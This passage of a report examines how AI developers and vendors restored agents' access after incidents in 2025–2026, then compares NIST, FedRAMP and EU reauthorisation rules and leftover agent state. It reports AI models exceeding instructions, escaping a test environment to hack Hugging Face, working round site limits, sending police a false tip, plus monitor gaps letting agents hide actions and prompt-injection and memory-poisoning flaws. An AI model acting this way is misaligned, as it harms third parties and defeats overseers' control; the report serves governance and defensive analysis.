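OpenAI's cases began with the behaviour of its own models. Before July 2026, the company gave a limited group of staff access to an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened next but doesn't give exact dates.

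The model took actions that nobody had approved and that OpenAI had not seen in earlier tests. In one case it was told to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it published them in a public code repository, following the submission instructions for the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the idea, and several later record-setting entries built on it, which pausing the model could not undo.

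OpenAI paused access and then changed both the model and the software around it. Engineers turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions. They also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because actions that look harmless individually can add up to something the user would have refused. The monitor can pause the session, and the user then decides whether to continue.

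OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring. By 20 July the model had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

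The evidence supports only a cautious return. OpenAI published no catch rate, its replays covered only failures it already knew about, and it acknowledged that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. The "low severity" rating was also OpenAI's own. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason, which a bank or a hospital might well have rated higher.

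The original trial had also been limited and monitored, so the main difference was how closely OpenAI could watch a session and how readily it could interrupt one. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt staff less often. It says this has not weakened them, but an organisation that restores access on condition of strict monitoring needs to know who may relax the monitoring afterwards.

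### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, which OpenAI had not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

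OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company brought the work back in stages. It fairly quickly opened a more limited and secure way to run code. Staff then reviewed each research job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

Of the companies here, OpenAI came closest to deciding afresh whether to restore each job's access. Even after engineers had dealt with the original weakness, a job had to meet new requirements for isolation from other systems and the internet before it regained access. OpenAI also removed some of the privileges that its research systems had held permanently.

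OpenAI tightened the requirements as it learned more about its models. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, and it applied its tightest safeguards to all work with Astra. On 18 August many jobs were still on hold because they had not yet met that standard. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, was also waiting. Other reinforcement learning had stopped for two weeks. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority for the new environments.

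OpenAI made more monitoring a condition of restoring access. Before July, it had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run that involved tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such training and evaluation of models above a set level of capability. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being watched.

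OpenAI treated the model mainly responsible for the incident separately from the jobs. A comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes a notice of 28 July in which OpenAI reported that it had deactivated and encrypted that model. Other models could therefore return to research while this one stayed deactivated.

Outsiders studied the behaviour but did not approve the restarts. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI credits an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. According to the same LessWrong comment, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after their initial data proved too limited.

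### OpenAI's September pause and offline restart

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the new safeguards, one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It is unclear whether the job involved had gone through the summer's reviews. Even a job that passes a careful review can gain unapproved access if the environment it runs in differs from what the reviewers assumed.

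OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during the pause. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with the most capable models. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of organised, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, so the proposal doesn't establish that every job had one when training restarted on 1 October.

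OpenAI tested the repaired environment with teams of its own AI agents, which it told to try to escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, and some reached the live internet. Engineers fixed these weaknesses, improved monitoring and the controls for shutting down jobs, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company disclosed all this on 23 October.

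These tests were more demanding than replaying old failures, because the agents could look for routes that nobody had thought of. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI concluded only that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online that they could also have hidden from the company's monitoring. A difficult route could still exist, as could an easy one that is visible to the monitors.

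OpenAI resumed training its models without restoring their live internet access. The models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This lets the company still train them to find information on the web while giving them less access.

OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, gives a reason for holding research models to a different standard from released ones. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, so there is less basis for trusting its behaviour. An agent that a customer already uses would not necessarily need the same restriction.

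On 18 November OpenAI was still training without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The company has set no date for restoring access and intends to continue offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" (The Verge, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*).

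OpenAI has also changed how a job keeps its permission to run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that the company announced in November. Every research job that uses an agent must have an approved safety case and receives an identification number when it starts. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If the monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room rejects the job's later requests. If Control Room itself fails, every request is rejected.

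A stopped job can still receive output for up to 35 seconds, because the system briefly stores the results of earlier permission checks to cope with the volume of requests. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembered permissions of this kind in 1975. The delay is short compared with the weeks that a forgotten token can keep working.

OpenAI makes these decisions itself. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This makes someone outside the research team responsible for the decision, but everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation that oversees it.

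### The monitoring that OpenAI relied on

All of OpenAI's restarts depended partly on monitoring, so gaps in the monitoring weaken the case for them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a pilot review that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity the company monitored and to find out whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring system.

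The reviewers found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitors. Another might have allowed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act with all the permissions of the person running it, which could have been far wider than its settings suggested. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the reviewers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, so the rest was outside the system even when it worked as intended.

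The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so the figures don't measure the safeguards in place when training resumed in October. They are more relevant to the long-running model, whose return under monitoring OpenAI had announced on 20 July. The review gives reason to doubt that "under monitoring" meant complete coverage, although it looked at internal monitoring more broadly and doesn't establish that this model's own monitor was faulty.

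OpenAI told the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public has only a broad summary of a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the published version, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed.

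In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such an assessment could provide more outside evidence for a decision about wider access, but being able to inspect a system doesn't give an evaluator the power to keep it switched off.

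### Anthropic's internal evaluations, October 2026

Anthropic started reviewing its models' activity in July 2026 and reported cybersecurity incidents on 30 July and 9 September. It then found that Claude models had also acted on live websites in ways their tasks did not call for. On 9 October the company extended an existing restriction and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

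In most cases, a model that could not finish a task as given persisted by working round the obstacle. Models submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server and reached public data that normally costs money. In one case, on 18 July, Claude sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal, while the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Because of the delay, the evaluations also kept their internet access for weeks after at least one incident that might have justified removing it.

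Alongside the suspension, Anthropic built tools to detect and block the behaviour, and began to remove or correct training exercises that had rewarded models for getting round restrictions. It stopped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It also plans to run the agents its staff use on central infrastructure with stronger isolation and more frequent checks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

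When Anthropic tested the new tools, they blocked every reported case, but the company did not restore access on that basis. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This is sensible because a tool that stops every known case may still miss a new one, and Anthropic was still searching its records for more cases.

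However, the condition is loose because no test or error rate defines "reliable", and Anthropic will judge for itself when its safeguards qualify. The October announcement set no date for restoring live access, and it is unclear whether any has been restored since.

### Amazon Quick, March 2026

Amazon Quick is a service for analysing business data that includes AI chat agents. Administrators can use a feature called custom permissions to block some or all staff from using those agents. For a time in early 2026, the service enforced this block in its user interface but not in the system behind it, so staff could still reach agents that an administrator had disabled. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026), the security company Fog Security reported the flaw on 4 March, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) began to deploy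 a fix on 11 March and finished the next day.

AWS rated the severity as "none", published no advisory and sent customers no notice. Fog Security's founder, Jason Kao, argued that AWS should have told customers because administrators had been unable to rely on a restriction they had set. In May AWS responded that no customer data had been at risk and customers did not need to do anything.

AWS's position has some merit. The flaw did not let anyone into another customer's account. The fix made the service enforce decisions administrators had already made, so there was no suspended access to restore and no obvious need for a new approval. The fix also arrived within eight days of the report, a shorter time than any of the interruptions with known dates in the other cases.

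But without a notice, administrators did not know they had anything to reconsider, and some might have had good reasons to do so. A company that had banned the agents to meet a legal or contractual duty would want to know whether staff had used them anyway. It might also have decided to stop using Quick, because AWS automatically created a default agent whenever a customer activated the service, and only custom permissions could block the agents. Amazon's general access policies had no effect on them.

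Like AWS's flaw, Asana's was an error in the vendor's own code, and Asana also reported no sign of misuse. Asana nevertheless warned its customers, offered them logs and let them choose whether to reconnect. AWS's customers could get similar information only by asking about a flaw they had no reason to suspect.

### How the cases compare

The interruptions with clear start and end dates lasted between 10 and 12 days. At the retailer's £1,500 a day for staff to answer emails in the agent's place, a similar pause would cost £15,000 to £18,000. Few small businesses would readily accept that cost, which is a good reason to return low-risk permissions early, as Salesloft did when it restored chat before all of Drift's outside connections.

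Independent evidence was scarce. Mandiant's work for Salesloft is the only clear example of an outside firm validating repairs before another company restored access. OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on their own tests to decide what their models could do, and Asana's customers had to rely on Asana.

These cases are also a poor guide to what most organisations do, because a company that patches an agent and switches it back on within hours usually leaves no public record. Asana, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their pauses, and the theft from Drift was too large to keep quiet. The Amazon Quick case is known because an outside researcher wrote about it, and many similar repairs may have gone unreported.

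| Case | What stopped | What came back | Who decided, and on what evidence | What was narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana's connector | The whole connector, on 4 June 2025 | The service on 17 June, and each connection when the customer chose | Asana for the service, after its own repair; each customer for its own connection | No permissions, but old connections did not resume automatically |
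| Salesloft's main platform | Its link to Salesforce, on 28 August 2025 | The link, on 7 September | Salesforce, citing Mandiant's validation | Drift remained excluded |
| Salesloft Drift | Its link to Salesforce on 28 August 2025, and the whole product on 5 September | Chat and reporting on 16 September, then other integrations in turn; return to Salesforce unclear | Salesloft for the product, with help from Mandiant; Salesforce for its own link | New credentials, shorter internal sessions and fewer privileges |
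| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff access, before July 2026 | Limited staff access, several weeks before 20 July | OpenAI, after replaying known failures | Closer monitoring, with the power to pause a session |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, in July 2026 | Individual jobs over the following weeks, with many still paused on 18 August | OpenAI, after checking each job against new security requirements | Stronger isolation, fewer permanent privileges and wider monitoring |
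| OpenAI after the September incident | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, on 20 September 2026 | Training and internal use, on 1 October | OpenAI, after its own agents attacked the repaired environment | No live internet access during training |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations | Live internet access for all of them, on 9 October 2026 | No return date in the October announcement | Anthropic, once it can establish that its safeguards are reliable | Some evaluations ended or moved offline |
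| Amazon Quick | Nothing | Nothing to return; AWS completed the fix on 12 March 2026 | AWS, without notice to customers | Existing blocks on chat agents now worked |

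## What do security standards require before a system is authorised again?

The companies that restored agents' access after an incident seldom named the person who made the decision. US federal agencies must identify that person, because a senior official has to formally accept the risk before an agency may run a computer system. The rule comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the federal government. Its central document on the subject, *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), is voluntary for private organisations, but it covers formal reauthorisation more fully than most standards do.

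### The official who accepts the risk

NIST calls this person the authorising official. An older version of the rules, which Tenable reproduces, requires the official to be a federal employee, senior enough to understand and accept the risk, and accountable for it. Staff can prepare the decision, but only the official can make it.

The official reviews a package of documents containing the system's security and privacy plans, assessors' reports on its controls, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for dealing with them. The official weighs the remaining risk against the value of the work, then either authorises the system, often with conditions, or refuses.

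A patch improves the evidence in the authorisation package, but it doesn't oblige the official to authorise the system. The official can refuse a fully patched system because it exposes too much data for too little benefit, or authorise one that still has a known flaw if the risk is tolerable for now.

This authorisation covers a whole system. An agency that used an agent to answer the public's emails would authorise the email system, including the agent, and separately approve the agent's account and privileges. After a flaw was found, the agency might need to reconsider the account, the system or both.

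### Ongoing authorisation and reauthorisation

Federal agencies traditionally reauthorised their systems every three years. Agencies that monitor a system continuously can now meet that requirement through ongoing authorisation, in which an official repeatedly reassesses the risk. Under NIST's definition, quoted by Rise8, a company that builds software for government, officials make follow-up decisions at agreed and documented intervals or in response to events. According to NIST (2021), the 2018 revision made ongoing authorisation a separate task.

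In practice, the official signs a memorandum that sets a review frequency instead of an end date. At each review, the official decides whether the risk of continued operation is still acceptable, as Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* explains. A system qualifies for ongoing authorisation only if it has already passed a full initial authorisation and the agency has a working monitoring programme.

NIST uses "reauthorisation" more narrowly, to mean a new decision made at a single point in time. A system whose authorisation has an end date needs one when that date arrives. Under ongoing authorisation, the usual cause is an event that raises the risk above the level the official previously accepted. The official can then order a review of the whole system from scratch, or a targeted review of whatever the event affected.

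New information about a threat or vulnerability can prompt the official to look again. So can a rise in the number of weaknesses that monitoring finds, a new mission for the system, a new authorising official, or a significant change to the system or its surroundings. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy. Its examples include:

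- a new or upgraded operating system or application
- changes to the network services the system uses
- a different way of processing information, including personal information
- changes to the security controls themselves
- credible information that someone is targeting the organisation.

None of these is automatically significant. Each agency sets its own criteria, and an upgrade needs no new authorisation if it leaves the system's security largely unchanged.

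When NIST proposed a definition and examples of significant change in 2009, reviewers debated them on a public wiki, preserved in OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009). One reviewer, Walter Houser, pointed out that agencies had previously decided for themselves which changes were significant, and that many had concluded none were, largely to avoid reauthorisation. But Houser thought a list of routine events would make matters worse, because agencies would put off useful upgrades to avoid the paperwork. Houser wanted reauthorisation only when a system's architecture, mission or technology had been fundamentally transformed.

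Both of Houser's worries apply to agents. The retailer would have a reason to delay security fixes if it had to repeat a long approval after every update. But if it could decide for itself that no update was significant, it might never review the agent.

### Does a vulnerability or its patch require a new decision?

Under NIST's framework, someone should reassess the risk when a vulnerability is discovered, but the discovery does not by itself cancel the system's authorisation. If the new risk is within what the authorising official already accepted, the system can keep running while engineers repair it. If the risk exceeds that level, the official has to decide again whether to authorise the system, and can withdraw the authorisation in the meantime.

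Correcting a faulty list of safe commands, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, restores a control the authorising official had relied on and would rarely justify a new authorisation. Replacing the model, as OpenAI did when it hardened its Atlas browser agent, changes how the system processes information and may change how well its other controls work. An agency could reasonably call that a significant change even if the vendor called it a security update.

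FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has gone further in sorting changes by type. Its control guidance, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, relies on NIST's definition of significant change and FedRAMP's own policies. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced a notification standard that treats regular vulnerability repair as routine, separate from "transformative" changes, which bring substantive new risks and need assessment. The standard classifies changes by their effect rather than by labels such as "patch" or "upgrade".

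CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) also gives agencies separate steps for vulnerabilities and incidents. An agency that finds a vulnerability follows the vulnerability playbook. If it discovers that someone has exploited the vulnerability on its systems, it starts the incident playbook as well, so installing the patch completes only part of the work.

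### Fixing and authorising are separate controls

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of detailed security requirements, which NIST calls controls. Six of them apply directly to an agent whose flaw has just been fixed.

| Control | What the organisation has to do | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SI-2, flaw remediation | Correct flaws, test updates and install them within a set time | Whether anyone should keep their access |
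| CM-4, impact analysis | Work out the security and privacy effects of a change before making it | Whether those effects are acceptable |
| IR-4, incident handling | Detect, analyse, contain and remove the cause of an incident, then recover | Whether the earlier privileges were justified |
| AC-2, account management | Approve accounts, set the privileges of each, review them and disable those no longer needed | Whether the whole system may operate |
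| AC-6(7), privilege review | Check at set intervals that privileges are still needed, and remove those that aren't | Whether the flaw is gone |
| CA-6, authorisation | Have a senior official authorise the system before it operates, and update that decision at a set frequency | How to repair the flaw |

*SI-2 Flaw Remediation* requires organisations to test an update for effectiveness and side effects before installing it. It doesn't require any authorisation, but it does require organisations to handle repairs through configuration management, the process for controlling changes to a system. Under CM-4, organisations analyse what the change will do. If they find a significant effect, the matter should go to the authorising official under CA-6.

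Whether the official learns of a change depends entirely on how the change is analysed. If an engineer describes a new model as a minor security update, the official may never hear about it, and the system will keep its authorisation without any individual control appearing to have failed.

AC-6(7) is the control in the catalogue that comes closest to requiring an organisation to reconsider an agent's permissions. In its discussion of the control, STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* explains that the need for a privilege may change with an organisation's mission, technology or threats, and that a review checks whether the reason for the privilege is still valid. If nobody can confirm the need, the organisation must act. The control covers software as well as staff, because NIST's definition of a user includes a process acting on someone's behalf.

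However, the organisation chooses how often to hold these reviews, and a security fix doesn't bring the next one forward. An agency that reviewed privileges every January and repaired its agent in February could comply with both controls and still leave excessive permissions in place for another 11 months. NIST's baseline also applies AC-6(7) only to systems where a breach would have moderate or high impact.

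Account management offers an earlier opportunity to require approval. AC-2, as reproduced by Continuum GRC, requires an organisation to specify a system's authorised users and each account's privileges. If a security team disabled an agent's account during an incident, the account manager could require fresh approval before enabling it. AC-2 lets the manager do this but doesn't require new approval for every suspended account after a repair.

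### What recovery standards check

NIST revised its incident response guidance in April 2025. The new version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3), follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a set of security outcomes that NIST published in 2024 for organisations of any kind.

Under the recovery section of NIST's framework, an organisation should verify that a backup is intact before restoring anything from it. It should then verify the integrity of what it has restored and confirm that the system is operating normally. NIST's examples include looking for signs of compromise and checking that engineers have dealt with the root cause before the system goes back into use. The organisation should declare the recovery over only when it has met its own criteria.

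These checks would serve the retailer better than trusting the vendor's release note. A team following them would look for leftover links and altered settings, and would have to explain what allowed the emails to steer the agent. The team might still not ask whether an agent that reads strangers' emails should issue refunds, because an agent can operate normally with permissions it should never have had.

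The framework allows organisations to ask that question. It calls for them to consider their critical work and security risks when setting "post-incident operational norms", so the state after recovery need not match the state before the incident. In a separate outcome, it calls for them to manage and review access permissions under least privilege. But the framework describes desired results without prescribing how to reach them, and an organisation could carry out the recovery steps without connecting them to a review of access.

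US agencies published something closer to a restart rule on 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents that highly capable agents cause during training and evaluation. The title reflects an executive order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal documents. (The SI in SI-2 is older and stands for system and information integrity.)

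According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network access limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also recommend a structured risk assessment, and that an organisation should start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if its leadership is satisfied with the risk. A summary by Inc. Russia adds that organisations should record their recovery decisions and the risk they have accepted. These steps resemble a federal authorisation, except that the decision rests with "leadership" instead of a named official.

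The practices cover the retailer's flaw only indirectly. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. An agent that obeys a malicious email is following an attacker's instructions, so the practices do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list is much closer to the definition, because nobody told it to do so. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents, but say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy them.

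### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has three projects that could produce standards for agents' permissions. None has yet produced a rule on restoring permissions after a vulnerability is fixed.

The most relevant work began in February 2026 at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with industry. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether authorisation policies could change when an agent gained new tools. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

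Booth and colleagues also listed standards the project might use. One of them, SCIM, lets organisations create, update and revoke identities across several systems, which would help a company shut an agent out of all of them at once. Another supports policies that change in response to events. The paper invited suggestions for preventing prompt injection attacks and limiting the damage afterwards, but did not ask what should happen to the agent's permissions once the weakness is fixed.

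The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE has since released a summary, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the work as a potential project and invites comments on a rolling basis.

In August 2026, two of the paper's authors drew on the responses in NIST's *Back to the Future* to advise against letting agents borrow people's credentials or hold long-lived keys. They recommend short-lived, narrow credentials that work only with the intended service. This would limit what remains usable after a flaw, but expiry forces a new decision only if someone has to approve the replacement. Nobody approves it when the support agent's software renews its inbox token.

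The August post also warns about approval fatigue, because a careless click is not evidence that someone made a decision. It does not cover how an organisation should reauthorise an agent after a flaw. NIST continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

NIST's AI centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote agents that work securely and can operate with one another (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). These areas of work include no requirements for revoking or renewing an agent's access.

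The same centre had asked in January for evidence on agent security, including how to assess agents and constrain the environments they run in (FedScoop, *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops digital identity standards, replied that many current risks come from weak governance, such as manually registered keys and "weak revocation paths". Without a reliable way to withdraw an agent's access, an organisation can't make restoring that access depend on a new decision.

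The third project adapts the existing SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI through overlays, which are versions of the controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes both as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision. These overlays could link SI-2 to AC-6(7), for example by requiring a privilege review whenever a fix changes an agent's model. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft for agents and offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications.

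### The EU rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before the system can be sold or used. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same user.

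Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

A simple security patch would therefore seldom need a new assessment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on products with digital components, is more explicit. Under its introductory text, a security update that reduces risk without changing a product's purpose is not a substantial modification. A replacement model is harder to classify under the AI Act because it might fix one weakness but make the system less accurate, which could affect compliance.

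A US authorising official can knowingly accept a weakness because the work is worth the risk, whereas a European provider has to show that its system complies with the law, even if a manager is willing to accept the risk. However, providers carry out many of these assessments themselves, so a new assessment doesn't always involve an independent assessor.

These obligations are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Most were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An ordinary customer support agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so even then the retailer might have no duty to reassess it.

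### How well the rules fit agents

NIST expects an organisation to draw a boundary around a system, describe what is inside it, and predict the effect of a change. This is difficult with an agent. The retailer's agent runs on a model hosted by one company, reads mail held by a second and stores files with a third. NIST's framework does cover outside services, and an organisation can rely on another's authorisation of a shared service. But the risk may come from the combination of services, as it does with the retailer's file-sharing connector.

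The agent may also find routes missing from the description. NIST acknowledged in August that agents can try several unpredictable ways to reach a goal, and that even a tightly limited agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An authorising official with an accurate diagram of the intended connections could still underestimate what the agent can do.

The speed at which agents change also makes authorisation harder. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of security companies, told NIST that static or rarely updated frameworks would struggle to keep pace with agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. A vendor that changed an agent weekly would make 156 updates during a traditional three-year authorisation. Fully reviewing every update would be impractical, but if none were reviewed, the official would be responsible for an agent that might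 differ greatly from the one described in the original authorisation package.

Some changes build up through ordinary use rather than arriving as updates, as the stored approvals did in the Gemini CLI experiment described earlier. CM-4 requires an analysis before a change, but such approvals don't go through change control, so there is no obvious time to do the analysis.

The framework can still be useful for agents. It defines a significant change by its effect on security, so an agency could decide that a new model, a new tool or memory that lasts between tasks always counts as one. Ongoing authorisation already allows reviews between fixed dates, and a targeted review could examine the agent's refund permission without reassessing everything else. But the agency would have to write the triggers for review itself, and it would have the same incentive to set them too high that Houser described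 in 2009.

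## What can outlast a fix and must be dealt with first?

A security fix changes how software behaves once installed, but it doesn't undo what an attacker has already done. A copied token still opens the same mailbox, and a sentence planted in the memory of the retailer's agent remains after a restart. The organisation has to find and remove such leftovers before it can sensibly decide what access to return.

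AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's workspace agents, shows how much can remain after a fix. Staff build these agents to do repeated jobs through apps such as Outlook and Slack, often on a schedule. Until June 2026, a malicious link could create an agent in the account of an employee who clicked it. The new agent could use apps the employee had already connected, and the attacker could turn off its approval prompts. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the web address that carried the attacker's instructions.

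That stopped anyone from creating more agents this way, but those that already existed no longer needed the link. *AgentForger Part 2*, from Zenity Labs, which found the flaw, describes a test agent that ran every five minutes without another click from the employee. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, so there may have been no such agents outside Zenity's tests. Zenity's timeline ends with the fix, and it is unclear whether OpenAI looked for any such agents or deleted them.

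A customer who wanted to be sure could check its own workspace. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), dated a few weeks before the flaw came to light, explains that administrators can retrieve every agent's configuration, a log of each change and a trace of each run. They could list the agents created before 8 June, ask each owner whether they had meant to build them, and delete any they had not. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* adds that administrators can suspend an agent, which would stop it from running while they check. The logs lag behind events, and OpenAI aims to include 99% of entries within 30 minutes. An agent scheduled to run every five minutes could run six times in that period.

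### What may remain and where to look

Much of what outlasts a fix is persistent state, which is whatever an agent carries from one task to the next. This includes its memory and its skills (packaged instructions, sometimes with code, for particular kinds of work). Other leftovers are in the services the agent uses.

| What may remain | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or copied credentials | Check each service's logs for use from unfamiliar places, or while the agent was off | Revoke them at the service that issued them |
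| Altered memory | Compare stored notes with an earlier copy, and trace new ones to their source | Delete the suspect notes, or wipe the memory if nobody can tell which they are |
| Added skills | Compare the files on disk and the skill registry with an approved list | Delete the extra skills and rebuild the registry |
| Schedules and triggers | List everything that can start the agent | Delete any that nobody can account for |
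| Changed settings | Compare approval prompts, sharing and tool access with the approved set-up | Reset them |
| Agents created while the flaw was open | List agents by creation date and ask their owners | Suspend them, copy the evidence, then delete them |
| Excess permissions in other systems | Check the agent's roles, accounts and shared links in every connected service | Remove them in that service |

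Memory is the hardest of these to clean, because a planted note can look like an ordinary one. The security company Radware found a flaw that could place a malicious command in ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI fixed it in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Blocking new commands doesn't by itself delete those already stored. At the retailer, a stored note that a certain customer never needs proof of purchase would look like company policy, and a search for suspicious words would miss it.

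Checking where each note came from is more reliable. If the memory records which conversation produced each note, the retailer can delete every note that came from customers' emails while the flaw was open. Otherwise, wiping the memory is probably best, since the agent worked without one when the manager approved it.

An agent may also have more than one memory. OpenAI keeps a workspace agent's memory separately for each user in ChatGPT and for each Slack channel, so clearing one leaves the others. Connections also need to be checked. In Slack, these agents generally use a shared connection or one set up by the agent's builder, so an employee who disconnects their own account may not end the agent's access.

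Deleting an agent's schedule may not stop it from running, because other software may also be able to start it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how to set up each method, and an administrator has to check both.

### A clean-up that missed 107 skills

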